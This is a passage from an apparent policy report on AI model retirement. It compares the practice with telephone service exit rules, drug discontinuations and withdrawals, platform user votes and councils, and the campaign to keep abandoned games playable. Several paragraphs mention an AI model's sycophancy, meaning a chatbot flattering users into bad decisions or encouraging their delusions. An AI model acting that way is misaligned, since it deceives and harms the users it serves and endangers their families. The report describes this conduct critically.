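Without a cap, each departure raises the charge for the remaining users, which may lead more of them to leave. The charge rises by $3 when the number of users falls from 20,000 to 10,000. When 200 are left, only someone with a very strong attachment to the model or a valuable product that depends on it would pay. OpenAI already sells dedicated capacity to some developers after a model's shutdown date, which amounts to charging the full cost to those who want the model most.

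With a cap, every other subscriber would pay less than three cents a month extra. But the provider would spend $294 a month more on each of the last 200 users than they paid, and other subscribers might reasonably ask why. Keeping twenty old models on these terms would add nearly 60 cents a month to every other subscriber's bill. A small provider with 20,000 other subscribers would have to charge each of them almost $3 a month to keep one old model.

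The example probably overstates the cost of keeping old models in one respect. A telephone company has to maintain a wire to each remaining house, whereas an AI provider could load an old model onto its chips for only a few hours a day, or make users wait for answers. Either would lower the fixed cost but make the service worse. But when chips are scarce, the real cost of using them for an old model is the value of what else the provider could have done with them, which may be much more than their price.

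### A duty without a territory

Utility law rests on a bargain that AI providers have never made. The state traditionally gave a utility a territory where no rival could compete and a fair chance to recover its prudent costs. In return, the utility had to serve everyone there at approved prices and could not leave without permission. If regulators made it keep an unprofitable line, it could spread the loss over customers who had no other supplier.

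OpenAI has no such territory. If a regulator ordered it to keep GPT-5.6 running at a loss, OpenAI would have to raise its other prices or accept lower profits, while a rival with no old models could undercut it. Applying the duty to every provider would remove that unfairness, but it would also give companies a reason to release fewer models or to label them all as previews, for which OpenAI and Google promise only about two weeks' notice.

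The lack of a territory does not defeat the analogy, however, because telephone companies have largely lost theirs too. The FCC's *Reducing Barriers to Network Improvements and Service Changes* (2026) notes that the old local carriers now hold a minority of the market for voice calls. In its lawsuit against California, AT&T (2026) dismissed the state's duty-to-serve requirement as a "monopoly-era" rule. Yet section 214 still applies, even to carriers that never had a monopoly. As competition grew, the FCC reduced the process to a warning, a few weeks for objections and a check that a substitute exists. Such a light process could suit a competitive AI market much better than a full rate case would.

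A process like the FCC's would do little for people attached to a model's personality. The FCC asks whether customers can still make calls and doesn't consider whether they liked the old service better. By that standard, GPT-5 was an adequate replacement for GPT-4o, and an objection from someone who had lost a companion would have failed. The process would help a developer whose product stopped working with the new model, or a freelance translator who needed time to test it.

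Telephone customers also have a stronger claim than chatbot users because losing a line can cut them off from the emergency services. The FCC kept its protections for emergency calls even as it removed others. Losing one chatbot model rarely cuts anyone off from emergency help, so there is a weaker case for a regulator with the power to refuse a retirement. This difference has less effect on the case for requiring providers to produce evidence, which doesn't depend on a provider having a territory or a duty to serve. When a provider announces a retirement, it could publish the old model's usage and running costs and let users say whether they would pay to keep it.

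## What do drug discontinuations and withdrawals show?

A drug company in the United States can stop selling a medicine without anyone's permission, whereas a telephone carrier has to apply before it ends a service. A company that stops for business reasons, such as low profits, has to warn patients but do little else. When a medicine is withdrawn because of doubts about its safety or effectiveness, there may be expert panels, public testimony and a formal hearing, and patients have sometimes used these to get a drug back.

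AI providers also withdraw models for both kinds of reason. OpenAI cited low use when it retired GPT-4o, but it had earlier reversed an April 2025 update to that model because the update made it sycophantic.

### Six months' notice and no duty to continue

Section 506C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act applies to prescription drugs that support or sustain life, or that prevent or treat a debilitating disease. *Discontinuance or interruption in the production of life-saving drugs*, the section's text in the U.S. Code, requires a manufacturer to tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) at least six months before it permanently stops making such a drug, and to explain why. The same applies to an interruption likely to disrupt supply. If six months' notice is impossible, the company must give notice as soon as practicable. FDA's *Drug Shortages* puts the final deadline at five business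 days after production stops.

The duty to report applies even when patients have an alternative. In draft guidance, FDA (2024) explained that a company must report regardless of its market share or how many equivalent products other companies sell. The company reports its plans, and the agency assesses how they will affect public health. A similar rule for AI would require a provider to give notice of a retirement even when it was sure the successor was better.

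Patients don't receive this notice directly, but the FDA has to pass the information to organisations of doctors and patients as far as practicable. However, FDA's *7 Things to Know About Drug Shortage Management* explains that the agency leaves some reported discontinuations off its public shortage list to avoid hoarding. That reason for secrecy doesn't apply to AI models, because ChatGPT's subscribers can't stockpile GPT-5.6.

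A company that gives notice late gets a letter from the FDA and has 30 days to explain why. The FDA publishes the letter and any reply within 45 days of sending the letter, unless it sent the letter by mistake or the company had a reasonable excuse. The Congressional Research Service's *Drug Shortages* (2018) mentioned no other penalty and listed tougher ones as an option for Congress. The FDA can't make a company keep producing a drug, but it can try to help fill the gap by speeding up its review of a rival product or its inspection of another factory. On the ladder from notice to veto, section 506C reaches only the second rung, and the company owes its reasons to the regulator, not to patients.

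European Union law requires less notice. Under Article 23a of Directive 2001/83, a company must tell the national regulator at least two months before it stops supplying a medicine, except in exceptional circumstances, and must give its reasons. In April 2023 the European Commission proposed extending the notice period to twelve months for a permanent withdrawal. Under the proposal, a company would also have to offer its authorisation for a critical medicine, on reasonable terms, to another company willing to sell the medicine before giving it up. Negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states reached a provisional agreement on the wider reform in December 2025, but the two-month rule applies until the new law takes effect.

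### What happened after Flovent

GSK's withdrawal of the asthma inhaler Flovent should have gone smoothly. Flovent contains a steroid that people inhale daily to prevent attacks, and doctors often prescribed it to young children. According to *Manufactured Crisis* (U.S. Senate Finance Subcommittee on Health Care Minority, 2026), GSK told the FDA on 2 June 2023 that it would discontinue the brand, and did so about seven months later, in January 2024. Another company, Prasco, had sold an "authorised generic", the identical product without the brand name, since May 2022.

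But many families had trouble getting insurance to pay for the generic. GSK dropped the brand mainly because of a change in the rebates that drug companies pay to Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes. These rebates grow when a drug's price rises faster than inflation, and in January 2024 a new law removed the cap on them. Flovent's rebates would then have exceeded its price, according to Mostafavi in *Children on Flovent for asthma more likely to stop inhaled steroids*. The generic had a lower list price but came without the discounts that other insurers had received on the brand, so it cost many of them more, and some refused to cover it. GSK acknowledged that about 75% of commercially insured patients had had coverage for Flovent, while only about half could get the generic without their insurer's prior approval.

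Kao-Ping Chua, a paediatrician at the University of Michigan, and two colleagues examined pharmacy records for 1.4 million children whose only inhaled steroid was Flovent and nearly a million who used other inhaled steroids. epocrates' *PAS 2025* (2025) reports that 41% of the children on Flovent in late 2023 received no inhaled steroid in the next nine months, compared with 35% in earlier years. Among children on other inhaled steroids, the figure stayed at about 38%. If the withdrawal caused the whole difference, about six in every 100 children on Flovent went without preventive treatment they would otherwise have had.

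This is the best evidence about Flovent because it includes a comparison group, although the trends in the two groups were not identical before the withdrawal. HealthDay's *Withdrawal of Flovent Led to Discontinuation of Inhaled Steroids for Children* (2025) reports that between 2021 and 2022 the share without treatment rose 1.4 percentage points more in the comparison group. That difference was in the opposite direction, so it probably doesn't explain the later rise among Flovent users. The effect was larger in children under six and in those on Medicaid.

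It is much less certain how many people became ill as a result. *Asthma Visits More Common After Flovent No Longer Manufactured* (Alban, Deckert and colleagues, 2024) studied 3.3 million patients of all ages who were prescribed Flovent's active ingredient. Hospital admissions for asthma were above the average for the same quarter of the previous two years, by 17.5% in the first quarter of 2024 and by 24.1% in the second.

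But the same data show that first-quarter admissions had already risen by 13% between 2022 and 2023, when Flovent was still on sale. By the second quarter of 2024 the group was 18% smaller than a year earlier, and the people who still had a prescription may have had worse asthma than those who had dropped out. Emergency department visits rose by only 6.5% and 3.6%. The withdrawal probably did some harm, but we can't tell from these figures how much.

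GSK said it had been telling doctors, pharmacists and patients about the change since early 2023. Two Boston doctors surveyed 43 parents in 2025, and about 42% reported at least some difficulty getting information about the withdrawal. One parent complained that it "happened abruptly with no real notice". The sample is tiny, but some developers in Kim's study had the same problem.

Naming a successor is therefore not enough if people can't get it on similar terms. An AI provider could solve this more easily than GSK because it sells to its customers without an insurer in between. When OpenAI retired GPT-5.5, for example, users complained that newer models would cost them more. OpenAI could have offered them a successor at the old price for a few months.

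Even people who can easily get a substitute may do worse on it. In July 2021, the US health service for veterans changed its preferred combination inhaler after a competitive contract negotiation. *Budesonide-Formoterol Metered-Dose Inhaler vs Fluticasone-Salmeterol Dry-Powder Inhaler* found that patients used more prednisone, a steroid that doctors prescribe for flare-ups, and more health care in general after switching. The new inhaler contained the same classes of drug, but as a dry powder, which patients have to inhale differently.

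### Eighteen months to leave Levemir

Long notice may also fail when patients can't switch drugs by themselves. Novo Nordisk is ending its long-acting insulin Levemir worldwide, according to the Irish health service's *Patient information leaflet for discontinuation of Levemir insulin*. In Britain, Diabetes UK reports, the health department asked professionals on 16 June 2025 not to start anyone new on Levemir, and issued a notice about the withdrawal in August. Supplies are due to end in December 2026, so doctors had about eighteen months to move their patients.

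In July 2026, thirteen months into that period, NHS North East London's *Managing patients ahead of the Levemir discontinuation* (2026) warned that many patients still needed to switch. Switching is difficult because no other insulin is a direct replacement. NHS North East London's *Important update* explains that patients need careful switching, education and closer monitoring of their blood glucose, all of which take clinicians' time. It also warns that stocks could run out early. Most developers in Kim's data also moved late, but they usually had to change only a few lines of code.

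When Novo Nordisk withdrew Levemir from the United States in 2024, patients and members of Congress objected. A spokesperson replied that the patents had expired and that "another manufacturer could produce the drug should they choose to", according to Reuters' *Patients push back against Novo Nordisk move to scrap an insulin product*. This did little to help patients, because no other manufacturer was making it. If an AI company keeps a retired model's weights secret, other companies can't offer the model even if they want to.

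### Two drugs that patients helped to bring back

In February 2000, the FDA approved Lotronex, made by Glaxo Wellcome (now part of GSK), for women with irritable bowel syndrome whose main symptom was diarrhoea. In one of the main trials, 41% of women on the drug reported adequate relief in all three months, compared with 29% on a placebo. But some users developed ischaemic colitis, in which poor blood flow damages the bowel, and others had severe constipation. By 10 November, the FDA had reviewed 70 serious cases, of which ten had led to surgery and three to death. The company discussed restrictions with the FDA but withdrew the drug on 28 November.

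Many patients asked the FDA to bring Lotronex back. They argued that the illness had kept them at home or out of work, that nothing else had helped, and that they should be free to accept a known risk. The consumer group Public Citizen, which had petitioned for a ban, thought the drug's modest benefit could not justify deaths from treating a condition that does not kill. The patients mostly got what they wanted in June 2002, when the FDA let the drug return for women with severe, long-lasting symptoms who had not responded to conventional treatment. The agency classed fewer than 5% of cases of irritable bowel syndrome as severe.

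Women started on half the original dose. Doctors had to enrol in a prescribing programme, confirm that they could recognise and manage the complications, and sign an agreement with each patient about the risks. Pharmacists filled only prescriptions that carried the programme's sticker. Ray Moynihan, writing in the *BMJ* in 2002, asked whether this was "a case study in regulatory capture, or a victory for patients' rights". The restrictions favour the second view, because the women's campaign did not expose everyone else with the syndrome to the drug's risks.

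Biogen Idec and Elan began selling Tysabri in November 2004 for multiple sclerosis, a disease in which the immune system attacks the brain and spinal cord. In a trial, the drug had cut relapses by about two-thirds compared with a placebo. On 28 February 2005, the companies suspended sales because two patients had developed progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy (PML), a rare viral infection of the brain, and one had died. They later found a third case, also fatal. Researchers re-examined about 3,000 people who had taken the drug in trials and estimated the risk of PML at roughly 1 in 1,000 over an average of eighteen months.

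At an FDA meeting in March 2006, patients argued that they were already losing the ability to walk or work, and that a 1 in 1,000 risk of PML was better than the disability they expected without the drug. The agency's advisers voted unanimously for its return, and the FDA approved this on 5 June 2006, on strict conditions:

- Doctors, pharmacies, infusion centres and patients all had to register.
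- Patients generally had to have tried other treatments without success, or been unable to tolerate them.
- They had to take Tysabri alone, because the first two cases had involved a combination with another drug that acts on the immune system.
- Staff went through a checklist for signs of infection before every monthly infusion.
- Doctors reported on each patient three and six months after the first infusion, and every six months after that.

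Since Tysabri returned to the market, doctors have recorded more than 800 cases of PML worldwide among people taking it, and many of these patients died. But close monitoring helped researchers work out who was most at risk, mainly people who had antibodies to the virus, had taken the drug for more than two years or had earlier used drugs that suppress the immune system. A blood test for the antibodies became available in the United States in 2012, so patients could learn much more about their own risk before deciding whether to take the drug. If the FDA had kept Tysabri off the market, researchers would have had far fewer patients to study.

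### How long a contested withdrawal takes

The makers of Lotronex and Tysabri withdrew their drugs themselves. A withdrawal takes much longer when the FDA wants it and the company fights it, as happened with Avastin and Makena. Both had accelerated approval, which lets a company sell a drug on early evidence but requires it to confirm the benefit in further trials.

The FDA approved Avastin for advanced breast cancer in February 2008, after a trial in which it delayed tumour growth by about five and a half months. Later trials found a delay of only about one to three months and no clear gain in survival, with side effects that included severe bleeding and heart failure. On 16 December 2010, the agency proposed to end the approval, and the manufacturer, Genentech, asked for a hearing. At the hearing in June 2011, women who believed Avastin was keeping them alive pleaded for the approval to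 stay. All six panel members voted against the drug, and FDA commissioner Margaret Hamburg revoked the approval on 18 November. Avastin stayed on sale for other cancers, so doctors could still prescribe it for breast cancer if someone would pay for it.

The women's testimony was sincere, but it couldn't show that Avastin worked. Some people with advanced breast cancer live for years on other treatments, so a woman who is doing well on Avastin can't know how she would have done without it. Women who had died, perhaps from the drug's side effects, couldn't testify. Trials with a comparison group are designed to solve this problem.

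Makena took much longer. It was a weekly injection for pregnant women who had previously given birth too early, and the FDA approved it in February 2011. A larger confirmatory trial of 1,708 women found almost no difference, with about 11.0% of those on the drug giving birth before 35 weeks, compared with 11.5% on a placebo. The FDA proposed withdrawal on 5 October 2020 but didn't grant the company's request for a hearing until August 2021. The hearing took place in October 2022, and the panel voted 14 to 1 against keeping the drug on the market. The agency withdrew its approval on 6 April 2023. Doctors could still prescribe Makena during the two and a half years between the proposal and the withdrawal.

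Listening to patients accounted for very little of this delay, since the Avastin hearing lasted two days and the Makena hearing three. Most of the time went on legal filings, preparation and deciding the result. In December 2022, Congress created a quicker procedure for withdrawing drugs with accelerated approval. It relies on written submissions, a meeting with the commissioner and public comments. The new procedure did not apply to withdrawals already under way, according to a note in the U.S. Code.

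### Suspending a drug before the hearing

US law also lets the health secretary suspend a drug's approval immediately, before a hearing, if the secretary finds that the drug is an "imminent hazard" to public health. The secretary must then offer the company an expedited hearing. The secretary can't delegate the suspension decision to the FDA.

The government is known to have used this power only once. On 25 July 1977, Joseph Califano, then the health secretary, ordered the suspension of phenformin, a diabetes drug that could cause a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. He delayed the suspension for 90 days so that doctors could move patients to other treatments. Some doctors who prescribed the drug sued to stop him and lost. A separate rule covers vaccines and other biological products. In August 2025, the FDA used it to immediately suspend the licence of Ixchiq, a chikungunya vaccine.

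The government rarely uses its power over ordinary drugs, mainly because companies usually withdraw a drug themselves once the evidence against it is serious. They face lawsuits and bad publicity if they don't. The possibility of an order probably helps the FDA persuade them, though its influence is hard to measure because orders are so rare.

| Drug | Start | End | Time | On sale meanwhile? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
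| Lotronex | Company withdrew it, 28 November 2000 | FDA approved its return, 7 June 2002 | 18 months | No |
| Tysabri | Companies suspended it, 28 February 2005 | FDA approved its return, 5 June 2006 | 15 months | No |
| Avastin for breast cancer | FDA proposed withdrawal, 16 December 2010 | FDA revoked approval, 18 November 2011 | 11 months | Yes |
| Makena | FDA proposed withdrawal, 5 October 2020 | FDA withdrew approval, 6 April 2023 | 30 months | Yes |
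| Phenformin | Secretary ordered suspension, 25 July 1977 | Suspension took effect, 23 October 1977 | 90 days | Yes |

A delayed decision about a drug harms different patients depending on whether the drug stays on sale in the meantime. While Lotronex and Tysabri were unavailable, patients who would have benefited from them went without. Avastin and Makena remained on sale, so the delay exposed patients to side effects for little or no benefit. A rule that gives users a hearing before a model's retirement would therefore also have to specify whether the model keeps running until the decision, with an emergency exception for dangerous faults.

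### From medicines to models

In the Avastin and Makena cases, a regulator wanted to remove a drug and its maker used its legal rights to resist. In AI disputes, it is usually the maker that wants to remove the product and the users who resist, as when OpenAI retired GPT-4o. OpenAI needs no approval to offer or withdraw a model in the United States, so it could spend two weeks hearing from users without starting a process like the thirty months of litigation over Makena.

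Restricted access is the most useful idea to borrow from medicine, because it is an alternative to keeping a model for everyone or removing it for everyone. When OpenAI brought back GPT-4o in August 2025, it limited the model to paying users. That controlled costs, but whether someone pays for a subscription has little to do with how much they need the model or how likely it is to harm them. A scheme closer to Tysabri's might have admitted only adults who already relied on GPT-4o, warned them about sycophancy, checked regularly for signs of harm and set a date for review. Those checks would have been more intrusive than a nurse's questions before an infusion, because they might have involved reading private conversations.

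Attached users would find it harder than the Tysabri patients did to show that they benefit. Nobody has run a randomised trial of keeping a retired model, and the studies of #keep4o and of companion apps measure distress, which is weak evidence of benefit. A provider could get better evidence quite cheaply by inviting users of a model it is retiring to apply for three more months of access, granting this to half the applicants at random, and comparing how the two groups' work and wellbeing changed. Nobody would lose access that they would otherwise have kept.

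Such evidence would matter most for a model with a fault like sycophancy, because the fault can make users value the model more. Lotronex patients wanted the drug even though they knew about the risk to their bowels, but someone whom a chatbot has flattered into a bad decision may sincerely report that it gives excellent advice. A chatbot that encourages someone's delusions can also endanger their family, who never agreed to the risk.

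The FDA could also hear patients and then rule against them, or against the company, because it neither sold the drug nor paid to make it. An AI provider reviewing objections to its own decision has money at stake. It might reject a good case for restricted access because it wants to use the chips for something else, or keep a harmful model because its users pay well. Outside reviewers could decide such cases more fairly, but they would need the provider's safety data and usage records. The FDA can demand a company's trial results before approving a drug, but reviewers invited by an AI company would see only what it chose to show them.

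## What happened when platforms consulted their users?

Social networks and online games, like AI companies, can usually change their services without anyone's permission, but a few have given their users a formal say in decisions. Facebook went furthest, promising in 2009 to obey the result of a user vote if enough people took part.

### Facebook's binding votes

In February 2009 Facebook changed its terms in a way that let it keep using people's information after they left the site. Users protested, and the company backed down. On 26 February Facebook (2009) announced that users could comment on future changes to its governing documents and sometimes vote on them. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the protest had shown that people felt "a real sense of ownership over Facebook itself".

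As Engelmann, Grossklags and Papakyriakopoulos, in *A Democracy called Facebook?*, describe it, the procedure had three steps:

1. Facebook published a draft and took comments, originally for thirty days.
2. If the draft drew more than 7,000 comments, users had about a week to vote on it.
3. The result bound Facebook if more than 30% of active users voted. Below that, it was only advice.

The promise covered policies but not products. Facebook said it would keep deciding when and how to release products, with no comment period and no vote. An AI company that copied this scheme would let users vote on its terms of service but not on whether to retire a model.

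Facebook held three votes.

| Vote | Active users | Votes cast | Turnout | Result | Votes needed to bind Facebook |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2009 | 200 million | Over 600,000 | 0.3% | 74% for the new documents | 60 million |
| June 2012 | Over 900 million | 342,632 | 0.04% | 87% against the changes | Over 270 million |
| December 2012 | 1.06 billion | 668,872 | 0.06% | 88% against the changes | 318 million |

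Facebook adopted its own proposals after every vote. In 2009 the voters supported its proposals, and the company said it would consider lowering the 30% turnout threshold for future votes (Ortutay, 2009, *Facebook to adopt new rules despite vote shortfall*). The threshold was still 30% in 2012.

A campaign by Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy activist, led to the June 2012 vote. EPIC's *Facebook Users Force Vote on Privacy Changes* (2012) credits his group with 30,000 comments on the German version of the proposal. Many people pasted the same sentence demanding a vote on Schrems's own list of changes. Facebook's chief privacy officer for policy complained to TechCrunch that a "viral meme" had triggered the vote.

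That November, *Proposed Updates to our Governing Documents* (Schrage, 2012) proposed abolishing voting because the 7,000-comment rule had rewarded the quantity of comments over their quality. Facebook put this proposal to a vote along with other policy changes. *Our Site Governance Vote* (Schrage, 2012) reported that 589,141 people voted to keep the existing documents, which included the right to vote. The new documents still took effect the day after voting closed.

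### Why the threshold was out of reach

Facebook's December 2012 user vote would have needed about 475 times as many voters to be binding. eWeek's *Facebook to End User Voting on Privacy Policies* pointed out that as Facebook grew, the 7,000 comments needed to trigger a vote became easier to collect, while the 30% turnout needed to make it binding became harder to reach.

Poor publicity made things worse. Engelmann and colleagues read comments from people who found Facebook's notice in a spam folder or secondary inbox only after voting had closed. Users also had to read long documents and open a separate app to vote. Facebook responded to similar criticism in June by saying it had shown notices about that vote nearly a billion times, according to Computerwoche's *User vote on Facebook privacy policies hasn't stemmed criticism*.

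Engelmann and colleagues note that Facebook knew how to raise turnout, because it had done so in an experiment during the 2010 US congressional elections, with messages showing people which of their friends had voted. But the increase was less than one percentage point, so similar messages would probably have left turnout in Facebook's own votes far below 30%.

The rule also gave people who liked a proposal no reason to vote. In many referendums with a minimum turnout, the existing law stays in place if too few people vote, but at Facebook a low turnout let the company go ahead with the change. Supporters could get the new policy without voting, and voting might help opponents reach the threshold. So opponents had to find most of the required 318 million voters themselves.

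A somewhat lower threshold would not have made the December 2012 vote binding. Even 1% would have required 10.6 million voters, about sixteen times the number who took part. The vote would have bound Facebook only if the threshold had been about 0.06%. Roughly one user in 1,800 would then have decided the data policy for everyone else, after a campaign that reached mostly people who already objected.

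Such a vote could also have blocked changes that nobody had campaigned against. Users had to accept or reject each package as a whole, and according to Schrage (2012), in *The Facebook Site Governance Vote*, the June package included changes made to comply with the law and to respond to regulators. (Asking a random sample of users would avoid the turnout problem, though not this one.)

The effect of the comments is less clear. Facebook said that by June 2012 it had processed more than 150,000 comments and made dozens of substantive changes in response. Engelmann and colleagues thought comments had little or no influence on the decisions. The December package fits both accounts, since Facebook clarified how it would share data with affiliated companies but still went ahead.

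### An elected council without formal power

*EVE Online* is a game in which many thousands of players fight and trade in the same fictional galaxy. In 2008 its maker, CCP Games (now Fenris Creations), set up the Council of Stellar Management, which players elect to advise the company. CCP stressed in its founding notice, *The Council of Stellar Management*, that the council would have no formal power.

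Under the current rules on CCP Games' community site, players elect ten members and the company picks two more from the top twenty candidates. Members sign a confidentiality agreement so that staff can show them plans for the game before release. They meet developers regularly online, and the company pays for them to attend a five-day summit in Iceland. The company can dismiss members who break the agreement or the code of conduct.

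In 2009 a CCP employee counted 128 topics that the council had raised and said the company had turned down nine, according to Slashdot's *CCP Speaks On Player-Elected Advisors For EVE Online*. CCP had added the others to its list of possible work or moved them up that list, but it had not necessarily done them.

A better test came in June 2011, when CCP replaced the hangar view, in which players could rotate and look at their spaceship, with a room called the Captain's Quarters. CCP later admitted in *Fixing some things and moving forward* that the room needed far more computing power and lacked some of the old view's functions. Players were already angry about a new shop for virtual goods and a series of leaked internal documents, so CCP invited the council to an emergency meeting in Reykjavik.

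In *Accord reached at CCP's special summit* (CCP Navigator, 2011), CCP said that the council had "vehemently demanded" the return of the old hangar view and had helped the company understand players' "emotional connection" to it. CCP promised to restore the view in some form, and on 18 October brought it back as an option, keeping the Captain's Quarters as the default for new players, according to CCP Games' *Is that a ship in your hangar*. OpenAI likewise restored GPT-4o as an option for paying users in August 2025, but CCP's arrangement lasted. In 2017 CCP removed the Captain's Quarters, which few players used, and kept the hangar.

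The council may not deserve all the credit. On 19 October, *CCP Focuses on the EVE Universe* (Svarthol, 2011) announced that CCP would cut about a fifth of its jobs and that subscriptions had fallen over the previous two months, a decline the company blamed on its own mistakes. Those losses came too late to explain a promise made at the start of July, but fear of cancellations could have contributed to it. The council probably helped by telling CCP which of many complaints mattered most and what would settle them.

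EVE Online's players voted at a far higher rate than Facebook's users ever did. In 2012 they cast 59,109 votes, a turnout of 16.63%, according to CCP Games' *CSM 7*. Their task was easier, because they were choosing people rather than studying a data policy. Engadget's *EVE Online's sixth CSM election results are in* (2011) reported that alliances of players had won several seats through disciplined voting.

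### Volunteers who stopped work

Reddit's discussion boards, called subreddits, depend on unpaid moderators who remove abuse and spam. In April 2023 the company announced that it would charge for its API, at a price that the developers of independent apps such as Apollo could not afford. Apollo had about 900,000 users a day, and many moderators relied on such apps for tools that Reddit's own app lacked.

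In June moderators protested by making their subreddits private, which shut out everyone else. Fortune (2023) counted nearly 9,000 closed subreddits out of more than 100,000 active ones. Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, told staff in a leaked memo that the protest had not significantly affected revenue and would pass (quoted in Morris, 2023).

Reddit made one concession, exempting apps that serve blind users and others with accessibility needs, according to Platformer's *Reddit goes dark*. The other apps lost access on 1 July, and Reddit replaced moderators who refused to reopen large subreddits. When the last big subreddits gave in, Gizmodo wrote that "Reddit won". In 2024 Reddit made the protest much harder to repeat by requiring moderators to get its approval before making a public subreddit private, according to Engadget's *Reddit policy changes make sitewide protests nearly impossible*.

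*Reddit Rehab* (Waltenberger, Voggenreiter and colleagues, 2025) followed 9,125 people who had posted in subreddits about the independent apps. On an average day, 22% fewer of them were active in the four months from August than in the four months before June. About 45% of those who had publicly threatened to leave did so. The researchers found no discernible effect on activity across Reddit as a whole.

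The 22% figure probably exaggerates how many people left because of the shutdown. Some would have left anyway, and anyone who came back under a new name was counted as gone. The 45% figure can help a company judge how seriously to take a protest, because it shows that users often carried out their threats to leave, but not reliably. Most people stayed because they could read the same discussions in Reddit's own app, an alternative that users attached to an AI model don't have.

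Moderators at Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, did better that year. They went on strike because the company had stopped them from removing AI-generated posts. *AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares* (2024) reports that the company negotiated with their representatives and agreed to let them remove such posts. Both companies needed volunteers, but Stack Overflow's moderators wanted permission to do their usual work, while Reddit's wanted the company to give up a new source of income.

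Wikipedia's editors had a similar dispute with the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that runs the site. In 2014 the foundation introduced Media Viewer, which opens pictures full-screen instead of on their description pages. In a poll of a few hundred German-language editors, a large majority wanted it off by default, and one of their elected administrators changed the site's code to turn it off. On 10 August the foundation introduced "superprotect", a software lock that stopped even administrators from changing that code.

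Nearly a thousand people signed a letter of protest. The foundation unlocked the page within weeks, and in November 2015 it removed superprotect. But Media Viewer stayed on by default, so the editors regained control of the page without getting the change they had voted for. The foundation could not easily have replaced the editors as Reddit replaced its moderators, because they write the encyclopedia and its licence lets them copy it to another site.

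### Appeals to the Oversight Board

In 2020, Facebook's Oversight Board began hearing appeals about individual posts. Users who have exhausted the company's own appeals can ask the board to restore a post or take one down, but they don't elect its members. The company, now called Meta, chose the first co-chairs, helped them select the other early members, and pays for the board through a trust.

Meta has promised to obey the board's rulings on posts unless doing so would break the law. It treats the board's policy recommendations as advice, which it must answer within 60 days. By the end of 2021, users had submitted more than a million appeals. The board had decided 20 cases and overruled Meta in 14 of them.

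The board has much less influence over general policy changes. In January 2025 Meta announced that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States and loosen its rules on hateful speech. In April the board criticised the company for acting hastily and asked it to assess the effects on human rights, but couldn't reverse the decision.

Retiring a model is a general change of this kind. Meta can restore one person's post without affecting many others, but an AI company would have to keep running an old model to give even one person access to it. A similar board would be better suited to individual claims after a retirement, such as one from a developer who says she never received the notice and needs another month.

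### What AI companies have asked the public

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, asked around 1,000 American adults what rules a chatbot should follow. The sample roughly matched the population on characteristics such as age and income. Participants used Polis, a website where people write short statements and vote on one another's. They wrote 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

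The researchers turned the statements with broad support into a constitution, a list of principles for training a model. They trained one small model on it and another on Anthropic's own constitution. The two models did about equally well on language and mathematics tests, and people rated them about equally helpful and harmless. The model trained on the public's principles showed less bias across nine social categories. This was a research model and did not replace Claude. In 2024, Anthropic added one principle from the exercise, about respect for disabled people, to the constitution for Claude 3.

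OpenAI published a similar exercise in August 2025. More than 1,000 people from several countries ranked possible answers to prompts on which people's values differ, and explained their choices. OpenAI compared their rankings with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. It then changed some passages and put off or rejected other suggestions. The direct result was a revised document, which doesn't show how much ChatGPT's answers changed.

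In a later and much larger consultation, in December 2025, Anthropic invited users of its own model, Claude, to talk to an AI interviewer about how they used AI and what they hoped for and feared from it. About 81,000 people did, but they were volunteers, so they may not resemble other users. The interviews were research, and Anthropic did not put any decision to the participants.

None of these exercises covered whether, when or how a company should retire a model. In the first two, the companies asked what a model should do, which most participants could answer without having used a particular one. A consultation about retirement would need to reach the people who use the old model. That should be much easier than it was for Facebook to reach a billion people, because the provider has records of who uses the model and can ask them inside the app.

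### Which kinds of user power lasted?

Facebook ended binding votes less than four years after promising them, without ever having to obey one. Reddit's moderators lost the power to close their subreddits at will about a year after they used it against the company. In both cases, users had a power that could harm the company, and the company controlled the rules that gave them that power.

EVE's council has lasted much longer. CCP Games' *Here's Your CSM 20!* (2025) reported 49,870 voters in the election for the council's twentieth term, the second-highest turnout on record. The council costs little and can't block anything, so the company has little reason to abolish it. It also warns CCP early about changes that might make paying players cancel.

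Chatbot users have less to bargain with than Wikipedia's editors because they don't do work that the provider would struggle to replace. Paying users can cancel their subscriptions, and OpenAI's decision to restore GPT-4o only for people who paid suggests that this matters. But a small group's subscriptions are worth little to a company with hundreds of millions of users, and people with free accounts have none to cancel. An advisory council could represent free users too, if they could vote for it and the company showed it retirement plans while they could still be changed.

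## What is owed to users of abandoned software?

An advisory council can help users only while the company still runs the service. After that, people who want to keep using the software need a way to do so without the company. Video game buyers have campaigned for this since 2024, and some GPT-4o users now want much the same from OpenAI.

### The Crew and Stop Killing Games

In 2014 the French publisher Ubisoft released *The Crew*, a racing game that needed a constant connection to Ubisoft's servers, even for solo play. Ubisoft shut down the servers in 2024 and began revoking buyers' licences days later, as Munch (2026) recounts in *"Stop Killing Videogames" Initiative discussed at the European Parliament*. Ross Scott, who makes online videos about games, responded by starting the Stop Killing Games campaign.

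The campaigners want publishers to leave a game playable when they stop supporting it, for example by releasing an offline version or letting players run their own servers. They don't want to own the game, and they don't expect the publisher to spend anything on it afterwards. They have also told EU institutions that they are asking for this only for games yet to be developed.

Campaigners in Europe used a citizens' initiative, a petition that the European Commission must answer if at least a million people sign it, though it doesn't have to propose a law. The organisers gathered 1,294,188 verified signatures and reached the required minimum in 24 member states, according to the European Commission's *14th valid initiative ‘Stop Destroying Videogames’ submitted to the Commission for examination* (2026). The European Parliament held a hearing in April 2026 and a debate in May, in which several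 members likened game shutdowns to planned obsolescence.

On 16 June the Commission declined to propose the law, more than two years after the organisers applied to register their initiative. GPT-4o was available in ChatGPT for less time than that.

### The case against a duty to keep games playable

In the European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the European Citizens’ Initiative* (2026), officials concluded that such a duty "would not be proportionate". They accepted much of what the industry had told them:

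- Cost: developers might have to rebuild a game to remove its dependence on servers, its anti-cheating system and its shop.
- Security: an unsupported game may become unsafe for players, and badly moderated private servers could damage the publisher's reputation.
- Licensing: a racing game may use real cars and trademarks under licences that expire. A publisher might also have to reveal trade secrets in its server software.

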